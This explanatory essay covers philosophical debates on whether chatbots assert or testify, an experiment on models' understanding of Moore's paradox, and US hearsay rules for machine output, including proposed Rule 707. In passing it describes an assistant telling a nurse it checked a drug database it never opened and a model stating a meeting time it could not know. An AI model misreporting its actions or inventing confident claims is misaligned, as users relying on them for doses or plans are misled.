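Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots seem to have the function of informing people. Developers tune them to give true answers, people would stop using them if the answers were rarely right, and many theories describe assertion as speech that aims at truth. Second, the same chatbot can switch between kinds of speech, such as asking a question, issuing a warning, quoting somebody or writing a story. People say that a model hallucinated if it invents a court case in a legal memo, but nobody complains if it invents one in a detective story. The complaint makes sense only if the memo presented the case as real. Third, chatbots behave much like people who assert things. Unlike clocks and thermometers, they can usually defend a claim, explain the reasons for it and withdraw it when someone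 shows that it is wrong.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) sorts theories of assertion into four families, which define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the speaker's commitments. Cappelen and Dever predict that all of these will prove too closely modelled on humans, and that a more abstract version will fit machines. For example, John MacFarlane holds that asserting something commits a person to withdrawing it if it turns out to be untrue, and one might ask what the equivalent would be for a machine. Cappelen and Dever didn't carry out this project, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category. Williams and Bayne think the project has poor prospects, since someone would have to produce the revised theory and then show that it improves on the existing ones.

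Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and attack two common reasons for dismissing them. They answer sceptics who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is woven linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is only linen and cotton and has no value. They answer those who cite the chatbot's strange mistakes by pointing out that children also make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. These replies show that some popular arguments are bad, but they don't by themselves show that chatbots assert.

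A weaker position, from *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that a chatbot's sentences can have meaning without any mental state or intention behind them. The nurse could then understand the sentence about the dose even though nobody had asserted it.

If chatbots do assert, they often do it badly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge, and attributes it to training that rewards answers people like. But only something that can assert can break a norm of assertion. For anyone who thinks models can't, the sentence is more like a faulty clock's reading, and any blame belongs to the people who built or relied on the model.

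### Can anyone hold a model to its word?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe how things are and those who interact with it can sanction it.

Whether a model meets the first requirement depends on how its developers trained it. A model trained only to predict text has the function of producing likely continuations, so it fulfills that function when it is given the opening of a hoax article and continues the hoax. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that such models can't assert. Further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what its sources support), may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. Two models could therefore print the same sentence about the dose when only one of them meets the requirement.

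Even the models with further training fail the second requirement, according to Butlin and Viebahn. They divide it into three conditions, which Williams and Bayne set out:

- Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility. People can do this with a chatbot.
- The speaker is sensitive to being tracked in this way. Some chatbots may be, because human ratings shape their behaviour during training.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think this would probably require a system that is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are or do.

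To show why the last condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't punish it.

This argument is persuasive about thermometers, but it doesn't prove that they fail to assert because they have nothing to lose. Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer also can't explain a reading, defend it or switch to another kind of speech. They argue that if engineers added these abilities, it would be less obvious that the thermometer asserts nothing. Anonymous letters raise another doubt, because a writer nobody can trace still asserts what the letter says. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the writer is at least the kind of being people can sanction.

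### What do people owe a chatbot?

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, approaches the question through what people owe each other in conversation. Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word when a conversation goes well, and argues as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have **discursive respect**, which is a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account and to act accordingly.
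2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a joint project in which people try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, and when she starts to explain you say you were only curious and walk off, you have broken something like an agreement.

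The main support for premise 2 is that people don't seem to have such agreements with chatbots. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is in mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari argues that respect within a joint project demands respect in return, so you would have owed the chatbot some if it had shown you any. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable about hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't real.

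The argument is weakest where it infers that a chatbot has no respect for us from the claim that we owe it none. Almotahari suggests that we owe this kind of consideration only to beings that disrespect can harm, for instance by making them feel small. On that view, users would owe nothing to a system that couldn't be hurt, even if it took their goals into account in every answer. Almotahari would say that such a system doesn't really show discursive respect. But the argument then depends on much the same claim as Butlin and Viebahn's, that nothing is good or bad for a chatbot. Cappelen and Dever dispute this claim in *Going Whole Hog*, where they discuss it as one of eight alleged deficiencies.

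Almotahari also cites the observation that training rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true, which suggests indifference to the truth. This applies more to a model trained only to predict text than to one also trained for correctness.

The narrow definition of assertion also limits the conclusion. The definition implies that very young children don't assert either, since we manage them and don't blame them for being uncooperative. Someone who uses the word in its broader, everyday sense could accept the argument and still think chatbots assert.

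### Whose statement is it?

A forum essay by the writer TsviBT, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), objects to people who publish a model's text as if someone had written it. Its central point is that two people might publish identical words with quite different thinking behind them, and this matters to readers who want to ask questions or see how the idea develops. Readers also need writers to stake some reputation on what they assert, because that is how readers learn to trust one person about maths and another about emotions.

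In the essay's example, David thinks a group should ostracise Alice. Carol has told him that Alice is a liar, and Bob has told him that she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both relied on Eve, David has only one source, and he can discover this by questioning them. According to the essay, a model's text consists of unsourced summaries that look like a consensus, so if he relied on that text instead, he would have nobody to question.

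Some commenters rejected the essay's claim that there is no mind behind such text carrying out investigations. One pointed out that GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself while working on a scientific task. This part of the essay describes the models of 2025 and has held up less well than the rest. But TsviBT also argues that even if models have minds, text that a model wrote isn't *your* testimony. Another commenter noted that nearly the same is true of text written by a hired ghostwriter.

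The most useful comment compares two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that readers can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim in arithmetic. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model generated both, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. In the nurse's case, the assistant's multiplication is like the number, and its claim to have checked a database is like the accounts.

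Perhaps a person or company asserts what the chatbot outputs. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks, but he is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne object that a typical chatbot has nobody in the father's position. When a phone reads out a text message from your brother, your brother is the speaker. But nobody at the company that built the nurse's AI assistant chose to say anything about this drug.

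The comparison works better if an institution has agreed to stand behind a system's output. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines, and a hospital that told its nurses to rely on the assistant might be in a similar position. Butlin and Viebahn still see a problem, because a person who reads out someone else's script is only a conduit. A spokesperson who chooses her own words does assert what her employer believes, but she needs abilities that chatbots may lack to do so. The hospital could accept that its assistant is only a conduit, though Williams and Bayne think this understates what advanced chatbots do.

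Users can also make a chatbot's statement their own. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) argues that journals can't reliably detect machine-written manuscripts and should stop trying. It says they need a guarantor instead, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts the professional consequences. If the nurse writes 1,050 mg on a patient's chart, she takes on a similar role, and the norms of assertion apply to her. Her position then resembles that of Matilda, the oncologist who had only Nancy's word for a diagnosis, although Matilda could name a person as her source.

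*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes this shift more generally. A language model inherits the products of human testimony but lacks the standing of someone who testifies, and someone can become answerable for its output when a person or institution takes it up. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of the sources or the reasons to doubt them. An assistant might therefore learn how pharmacists write about doses but lose the notice that corrected one of their figures.

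### Loudspeakers and toddlers

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller defend machine assertion by considering what hearers learn. When an airport employee announces a gate change over a loudspeaker, passengers learn of the change. They seem to learn it in the same way when a computer makes the announcement, so it is hard to see why only the employee's announcement should count as an assertion. Freiman and Miller call the computer's announcement **quasi-testimony**. Its designers intended it to seem enough like testimony to hearers, and it conforms to a standard similar to the one for human testimony. Weng Hong goes further in *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), defending "technological testimony" and arguing that the "quasi" is unnecessary.

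Almotahari replies that passengers learn from the two announcements in different ways, because the employee's cooperation helps explain how they gain knowledge from hers. Almotahari makes an exception for an employee who makes the announcement mindlessly. That seems to concede a good deal, since passengers can rarely tell whether she is paying attention and learn about the gate either way. Williams and Bayne object instead that Freiman and Miller's category includes the digital timestamp on a photograph, so it misses what is distinctive about chatbots.

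Another option is to treat a conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* attributes such a view to Ruyant, who describes chatbot outputs as props in a game. Users might pretend that a chatbot is telling them things, much as a child can pretend that a cardboard box is a fire engine without believing that it can put out fires. Williams and Bayne object that such views treat the difference between a chatbot and a calculator as a difference in how well each supports the pretence. They think chatbots really are closer than calculators to being speakers.

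They propose that chatbots are **proto-asserters**, which have some of the features of a speaker who makes assertions, or have them only partly. They compare chatbots to toddlers. A toddler asked what she did today might answer "Zoo!", which resembles her older brother's assertion that they went to the zoo. But she may only half understand her words, and she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy. Children gradually acquire the abilities that assertion requires, much as they learn to walk.

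On this view, the usual objections show only that chatbots have some abilities to a limited degree:

- **Understanding.** A blind person can partly grasp the concept "red" from how it relates to other concepts, and a chatbot might do the same.
- **Belief.** Marks and Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. When they altered this activity, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false.
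- **Awareness of other minds.** Williams and Bayne accept that the chatbots of the time reasoned unreliably about what other people think, but toddlers are limited in this respect too.
- **Sanctions.** Some chatbots meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions.

Green and Michel doubt that a speech act can be partial, because a person has either promised something or not. Williams and Bayne's view seems more plausible for children, and it explains why both sides of the debate have good arguments. It is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Parents are responsible for what a toddler says, and nobody would ask a toddler what dose of a drug to take. A chatbot may have far more information than the person asking, so someone has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

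### What may the nurse believe?

The nurse's grounds for believing the usual dose depend on what kind of statement it is:

| If the output is | What could support her belief | Whom she could hold responsible |
|---|---|---|
| the assistant's own assertion | anything that supports believing a person, perhaps including default trust | the assistant, if sanctions can affect it |
| quasi-testimony | evidence that it meets the standard she would expect of a pharmacist | the people who designed or deployed it |
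| an instrument reading | evidence that it is accurate about doses | the people who built, chose or maintained it |
| the hospital's assertion | the hospital's reliability and its endorsement of the output | the hospital |
| make-believe | independent evidence that the game reflects the facts | anyone who presented it as more than a game |

Cummins (2026) notes in *Can Machines Testify?* that if a model's output can't be testimony, we can't use theories of testimony to justify beliefs based on it. This would matter little to reductionists, who already ask for positive reasons to trust a speaker, because the nurse can collect similar evidence about an instrument. It would matter more to non-reductionists, whose default right to trust applies to testimony. The nurse may be no worse off without that default, since Lackey's example of the aliens' notebook suggests that we shouldn't extend it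 to every text in fluent English.

Almotahari stays neutral in that dispute and accepts that hearers might learn from a model as they learn from a reliable clock. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished informants, who tell us things, from indicators, which we can use to find things out. Some courts draw a similar line by declining to treat a machine as a declarant, the person who made a statement. But an ordinary clock indicates only the time, while an assistant answers questions about almost everything, so its reliability on one subject may be little evidence of its reliability on another.

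The nurse's evidence needn't be weaker just because nobody has given her their word, as the case of Evelyn, the eavesdropper, suggests.

### Do models understand what assertion requires?

Much of this debate concerns what a model is, but researchers can also test whether models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of Moore's paradox about belief, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They tested 12 models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Eleven came from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, whose weights are public, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

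The researchers wrote three sentences for each of 200 propositions. The Moorean sentence ended "but I don't believe that", the ordinary one "but that's okay", and the contradiction "but it isn't". The models had to say whether a speaker called Robin made sense if she sincerely said each sentence. Overall, they accepted the ordinary sentences most often, then the Moorean sentences, then the contradictions, which is also how people rank them. The models' judgments mostly stayed the same when the wording changed, so the models weren't just recognizing a memorized string.

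The researchers then changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed." She reads it out and adds "but I don't believe that", which is perfectly sensible, because she hasn't asserted that the gate is closed. Two control sentences showed whether the classroom setting made everything more acceptable:

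| What Robin says in class | Change in acceptance, with reasoning | Change in acceptance, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 points | +40 points |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | +10 points |

The last sentence is the better control because its first half isn't on the worksheet and the ordinary sentence had less room to improve. With reasoning, the models responded almost entirely to whether Robin was reading or asserting. Without reasoning, the setting may explain 10 or 15 of the 40 points.

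Models could reach these judgments by considering what Robin's situation allows her to say, or by recalling what they have read about the paradox. To separate these explanations, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how listeners interpret speakers. In this framework, a listener who hears an utterance *u* judges how likely it is that the speaker is in situation *s*:

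L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S(*u* | *s*)

Here P(*s*) is how likely situation *s* was beforehand, and S(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say *u*. If she would never say *u* in that situation, S is zero and so is the whole product. A consistent listener must then rule the situation out, however likely it seemed before.

Norms of assertion affect which sentences the speaker can choose. The researchers compared a belief norm with a justification norm, which requires good grounds for a claim and is close to Lackey's norm. The two give different results in only one of these situations:

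| Robin's situation | Could she say "It's closed, but I don't believe that" under the belief norm? | Under the justification norm? |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it | no | no |
| It is closed, but she has no evidence and no view | no | no |
| It is closed and looked closed when she checked, but a feeling makes her believe it is open | no | yes |
| It is open, and she is reading aloud from notes that say it is closed | yes | yes |

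The researchers asked each model how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations of this kind, and separately how likely each situation was if she had said a particular sentence. When predicting what Robin would say, most models were closer to the belief norm. For example, if Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it, nearly all the models rated it as possible that she would say it isn't safe. Under the belief norm, Lackey's grieving paediatrician should not have reassured the parents.

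This finding may be less about norms than it seems. The models rated what Robin was likely to say rather than what Robin should say, and people do usually say what they believe. The study also didn't test the knowledge norm, so the result doesn't show that the models prefer belief to knowledge.

As listeners, the models often accepted that Robin might have said the Moorean sentence in situations where, as speakers, they had ruled it out. The rate of this error ranged from 2% to 34% across the model families without reasoning, and rose to between 27% and 58% with reasoning.

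The models' written reasoning was consistent with this. When the Moorean sentence came without context, the models reasoned from a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, to the answer "No" in 70% of the traces. They did not use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert in any of the 1,741 traces. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat this as supporting evidence only. They conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The classroom results complicate this slightly, because the models correctly didn't apply the rule to someone reading aloud.

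The experiment is relevant to the objection that chatbots don't understand the norms of assertion. It suggests that these models understand them only partly, though larger models may do better. The experiment doesn't address whether people can sanction a model or owe it respect, or measure whether models follow any norm themselves, since every question was about Robin. A model could judge all of her sentences correctly and still tell a nurse that it had checked a database it never opened. A model that failed the test might also be careful about its own claims, just as many honest people couldn't explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence.

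## How does the law treat secondhand statements, and does machine output count as hearsay?

In a US federal court, a witness usually may not repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it is true. This hearsay rule covers only what people say, and courts have mostly held that it doesn't cover a machine's output. Suppose the dose harms the nurse's patient and his family sues the hospital. The other side can object if the nurse repeats what a colleague told her about the usual dose, but a hearsay objection may fail if she repeats the AI assistant's answer. Many lawyers consider this a gap in the rules, but they disagree about how to fill it.

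### What a witness may say

Federal Rule of Evidence 602 lets a witness testify to something only if a jury could reasonably find that she has **personal knowledge** of it, meaning that she perceived it herself. Suppose a trial depends partly on whether a patient's infusion pump alarm was sounding at noon. Priya, a visitor at the next bed, heard it and told Tom, a porter who had been elsewhere in the building. Rule 602 bars Tom from testifying that the alarm was sounding, because he didn't hear it.

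He might say "Priya told me the alarm was sounding at noon" instead. He heard her say it, so he has personal knowledge of her statement and Rule 602 no longer stops him, but the hearsay rule does. Rule 801 calls the person who made a statement the **declarant**, in this case Priya. It defines **hearsay** as a statement that the declarant did not make while testifying at the current trial and that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it.

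The same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. If Tom passed on Priya's remark to the nurse at five past twelve, the family could use his testimony to prove that the nurse had been warned, even if Priya had misheard. The nurse could also repeat the assistant's answer just to explain why she gave 1,050 mg. Hearsay becomes an issue only if someone uses the answer to prove that 1,050 mg was the right dose.

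Under Rule 805, every statement in a chain needs its own exception or other route into evidence. Suppose the ward manager routinely logs incidents, and one entry reads "Visitor says pump alarm was sounding at noon." The exception for records that an organisation keeps as a regular practice may cover the manager's entry, but it doesn't cover the visitor's remark, because she had no duty to report accurately to the hospital. Without another route for her remark, the log can't be used to prove that the alarm was sounding.

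These rules are much stricter than any norm of assertion that philosophers have proposed. If Priya is reliable, Tom may well know that the alarm was sounding and could properly say so over lunch, but a court would still want to hear it from Priya.

### Why courts distrust hearsay

A witness swears an oath and can go to prison for perjury. The jury can watch her speak, and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine her. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Priya spoke to Tom under none of these conditions. Questioning Tom about the alarm achieves little, because he knows only what she told him.

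Watching a witness probably helps less than lawyers once believed. In laboratory studies, people who try to judge from a stranger's manner whether she is lying do only slightly better than chance. There is a better case for cross-examination, because a lawyer can use it against each of the four risks that lawyers associate with hearsay:

| Risk | How Priya's remark might mislead | What a lawyer could ask her |
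|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | She made it up because she disliked the nurse | Had you argued with the nurse that morning? |
| Ambiguity | By "the pump" she meant a different patient's | Which pump do you mean? |
| Faulty memory | She heard it at one o'clock, not noon | What else was happening at the time? |
| Faulty perception | She heard a phone ringing | How far away were you? |

A juror who relies on Priya's words has to infer what she believed from what she said, and then what happened from what she believed. The first inference can go wrong if she was insincere or ambiguous, and the second can go wrong if she misperceived or misremembered what happened.

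Many of the exceptions apply where circumstances reduce one of these risks. If Priya shouted "That alarm's going off!" as it began, she had no time to forget and little time to make something up. The exceptions don't always make much psychological sense. Courts admit an "excited utterance" because someone in shock is supposedly too upset to lie, but shock can also make people worse observers.

The rules are also more lenient when lawyers can question the person who made the statement. A proposed amendment to the federal rules would make any witness's earlier statements admissible if they contradict the witness's testimony. The reasoning is that lawyers can ask the witness which version is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, expected the amendment to take effect on December 1, 2026, if it received the remaining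 approvals.

### What experts may take from others

Expert witnesses have much more freedom. Rule 702 lets an expert give an opinion if the party calling her shows that, more likely than not, her specialised knowledge will help the jury, her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and she has applied them reliably to the case.

Rule 703 exempts experts from the requirement of personal knowledge. An expert may base an opinion on what other people told her, even if those statements are inadmissible, as long as experts in her field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. A doctor testifying about a patient's kidney damage can use laboratory reports, nurses' notes and what the patient's wife said. Doctors make life-and-death decisions on such information, so it would be odd for courts to require more. But the expert normally can't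 repeat the hearsay to the jury. The party calling her may disclose it only if its value in helping the jury evaluate her opinion substantially outweighs the risk that jurors will treat it as proof.

An expert's general knowledge is mostly secondhand too. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to a proposal by the evidence scholars Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn, traces an expert's testimony back through her graduate adviser, the articles she has read and the people who gave her background information. A court could not call all these sources as witnesses, and in practice Rule 703 allows for the division of labour that Bird and Hills consider essential to science.

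Courts don't let an expert merely repeat another expert's conclusion, though, so Matilda, the oncologist who had only Nancy's word for a diagnosis, would probably fare badly as a witness.

### The analyst who wasn't there

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives the accused the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Since 2004, the Supreme Court has read this to mean that prosecutors generally can't use a "testimonial" statement, roughly one made with a future prosecution in mind, unless the person who made it testifies. If that person is unavailable, the defendant must have had an earlier chance to cross-examine them.

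*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) concerned whether prosecutors could avoid this requirement by calling an expert. Police in Arizona had seized suspected drugs from Jason Smith, and Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested them. Rast left the laboratory before the trial, so the state called another analyst, Greggory Longoni, who hadn't worked on the case. He read Rast's notes and report, described to the jury what she had done, and gave what he called his independent opinion that the substances were methamphetamine and cannabis. The jury convicted Smith.

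The Arizona courts allowed this on the theory that Longoni mentioned Rast's notes only to explain the basis of his opinion, not to prove that they were true. The Supreme Court disagreed. However skilled Longoni was, his opinion had value only if Rast had run the tests she described on the substances from Smith's case and got the results she recorded. A statement that supports an expert's opinion only if it is true is therefore offered to prove that it is true. The Court sent the case back for the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's statements were testimonial.

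This reasoning complicates Rule 703. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that the rule already restricts what an expert may disclose to the jury, so the decision changes little if it concerns only disclosure. But lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report without disclosing it, though most seem to think not. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, wrote that the Supreme Court will probably have to settle the matter, and the committee postponed any amendment.

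The stricter reading seems to fit the Court's argument better. If Longoni had said only "In my opinion, this is methamphetamine", the jury would have depended on Rast just as much, and would have been less likely to realise it.

### Why a machine is not a declarant

The prosecution would have had an easier time if a machine had produced Rast's results. Rule 801 defines a statement as a *person's* assertion and a declarant as the *person* who made it. Most US courts read these words literally, so they don't treat results produced by a machine as hearsay.

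In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered whether a Google Earth image and a marker on it were hearsay. Border agents had arrested a man near the Mexican border and said he was on the American side. He said he was still in Mexico. The prosecution showed the jury a satellite image from Google Earth with a digital tack, labelled with the coordinates of the arrest. The court held that the image wasn't hearsay because, like a photograph, it asserted nothing. The tack was a harder case because it did assert that those coordinates were at that spot. If a person had placed and labelled it by hand, it would have been hearsay. But the program had placed it automatically after someone typed in the coordinates, so the court found that no person had made the assertion.

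The court recognised that programs can malfunction and people can tamper with them. It said these problems fall under the separate rules on **authentication**, which require a party to show that an item is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this for machine output by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. This is usually easy to satisfy, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could accept the showing.

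Treating machines this way can remove human witnesses from a case. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a laboratory director testified that a driver's blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. He relied on printouts, and the technicians who had run the machines didn't testify. The Fourth Circuit appeals court held that the statements in the printouts came from the machines, not the technicians, so the defendant had no right to confront the technicians about them. Rast's notes, by contrast, recorded what she had done. Together, the two cases mean that a defendant can insist on questioning fewer people as a laboratory automates more of an analyst's work.

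This matters more for an AI assistant than for a machine that measures blood alcohol, because an assistant can offer conclusions on almost any subject. Jeffrey Bellin, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt, argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. A sensible judge would probably exclude this testimony, for instance under Rule 403, which covers evidence that is more prejudicial than useful. But if the officer had testified that a neighbour reached the same conclusion, the judge could easily have excluded it as hearsay.

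### Roth's case for other safeguards

The most influential analysis of the problem is *Machine Testimony* (2017) by Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley. Roth argued that courts force machine output into categories that don't suit it, treating it as hearsay, as a physical object like a knife, or as the method behind a human expert's opinion. She called the results "intellectually incoherent" and thought they left juries poorly equipped to judge whether a machine was credible.

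Roth observed that jurors often have to trust a machine in much the same way as they trust a person, and that machines have their own versions of the hearsay risks. She called these **black box dangers**:

- A machine can be false by design. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. The software had no intention to deceive anyone, but its output was as misleading as a lie.
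- A machine can be inarticulate, so that people misread what it reports. A juror might take "match probability: one in a million" to mean that there is only one chance in a million that the defendant is innocent.
- A machine can be analytically unsound, because of bad data, a programming error or a false assumption in its model.

A 2016 murder case in New York state shows why the third danger is hard to detect from the output alone. Two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same DNA mixture from under the victim's fingernails. STRmix linked the defendant to the mixture, but TrueAllele did not. Both presented their results as calculations, and nobody could have told which was right by reading the results more closely. The judge excluded the STRmix result, and the defendant was acquitted.

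Roth suggested safeguards better suited to machines than treating every machine as a declarant. These include standards for how developers design and test software, pretrial access for the opposing side, ways to impeach a machine's credibility, jury instructions and, in some cases, a requirement of corroboration. She also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, which would give defendants a right to meaningful ways of challenging it.

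Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, extends her argument to other sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose, such as animals and absent declarants. When a sniffer dog sits down beside a suitcase to signal that there are drugs inside, a defence lawyer can't ask it why, but can ask for its record of false alerts. Roth's approach is persuasive because she starts with what could be wrong with the evidence, then looks for a way to find out.

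### Human statements inside machine output

Some computer output is a person's statement rather than a machine's. If Priya sends Tom an email about the alarm, her words are still hearsay when he prints it. The computer stored her statement without verifying it. A GPS receiver, on the other hand, calculates a position that no person has asserted.

A language model doesn't fit neatly into either category. If Tom asks one to summarise Priya's email, and it writes "The pump alarm was sounding at noon", the sentence is new, but its only support is Priya's word. Whether such a summary can be admitted in court as machine output came up in connection with *Malia LLC v. State Farm*, a July 2025 decision by the federal district court for western Tennessee. *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*, a post on the legal blog internetcases, addresses this question.

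Having a machine paraphrase a statement should not stop it from being hearsay. Under Rule 805, courts look at each statement in a chain, and Priya's is still part of the chain after the paraphrase. *Smith* supports the same conclusion, since the summary, like Longoni's opinion, has value only if the underlying statement is true. If paraphrasing were enough to avoid the hearsay rule, anyone could make inadmissible documents admissible by running them through a chatbot.

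This is easy to apply when someone can point to the original email. It is much harder when a model's claim comes from its training. The assistant's four claims to the nurse would raise different problems if somebody offered them to prove that they were true:

| The assistant's claim | Whose statement is underneath it? | What a court might do |
|---|---|---|
| The file gives a weight of 70 kg | The person who recorded the weight | Apply the hearsay rule to the file, and probably admit it as a hospital record |
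| The usual dose is 15 mg per kg | Authors nobody can identify | Struggle, since there is no particular human statement to examine |
| The dose is therefore 1,050 mg | Nobody's, apart from the two figures it uses | Let the jury do the multiplication |
| It checked an interaction database | Nobody's | Prefer the log of tool requests |

The hearsay rule gives its strangest result for the usual dose, because a claim may get past the rule more easily the less anyone can say about where it came from. If the nurse tried to prove the dose by reading from a pharmacology textbook, the book would be hearsay. The exception for learned treatises would let a lawyer read the passage to the jury, but only in connection with an expert's testimony and after someone had established that the book was a reliable authority. If she instead repeated the dose from an assistant trained on that textbook and on thousands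 of carelessly written web pages, there might be no hearsay objection.

If the nurse adopts the assistant's answer by writing 1,050 mg on the chart, the entry is her own statement, and lawyers can cross-examine her about why she wrote it.

### Proposed Rule 707

The advisory committee began studying AI evidence around 2023. It worried that evidence an expert would normally present, such as a judgment that two faces match, could reach the jury through someone who merely "pressed the button". If an expert uses AI to form an opinion, Rule 702 already requires her to show that the method is reliable, and lawyers can question her about it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes an expert whose use of ChatGPT for a report backfired in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in 2026. But if nobody calls an expert, Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply.

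In August 2025, the committee published a draft of a new Rule 707, covering "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. The machine's output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

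The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The main disagreements were these:

- **Is there a problem yet?** A few commenters saw no problem to address so far and wanted the committee to wait and see how AI develops. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases.
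- **Would the rule make things worse?** The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence, presumably by showing them a way to do without an expert. Roth's answer, which appears in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, was that "the status quo already allows this".
- **What should it cover?** Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions".
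- **Should machines have their own standards?** Some commenters objected to borrowing requirements written for human experts. Testimony for the January 15 hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that the committee could define standards for machine opinions itself, and that getting the rule right was worth the extra time. The difficulty with separate standards is that a program might then have to pass one test when an expert presents its results and a different test when nobody does.

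Roth's reply to the Washington Legal Foundation is legally convincing, because a rule that adds a requirement can't make evidence easier to admit. But lawyers might still see the rule as encouragement to offer such evidence.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the draft and planned to ask technology experts about it in the autumn. The changes, which Furman's report sets out in full, were substantial:

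| | Published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert | Products of "artificial intelligence" offered without an expert |
| Test | Rule 702's four requirements | Essentially the same four, written out |
| Is an expert needed? | The text doesn't require one | Ordinarily yes, to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof may do "in exceptional circumstances" |
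| Notice to the other side | None required | Reasonable notice required |
| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a court may accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them |

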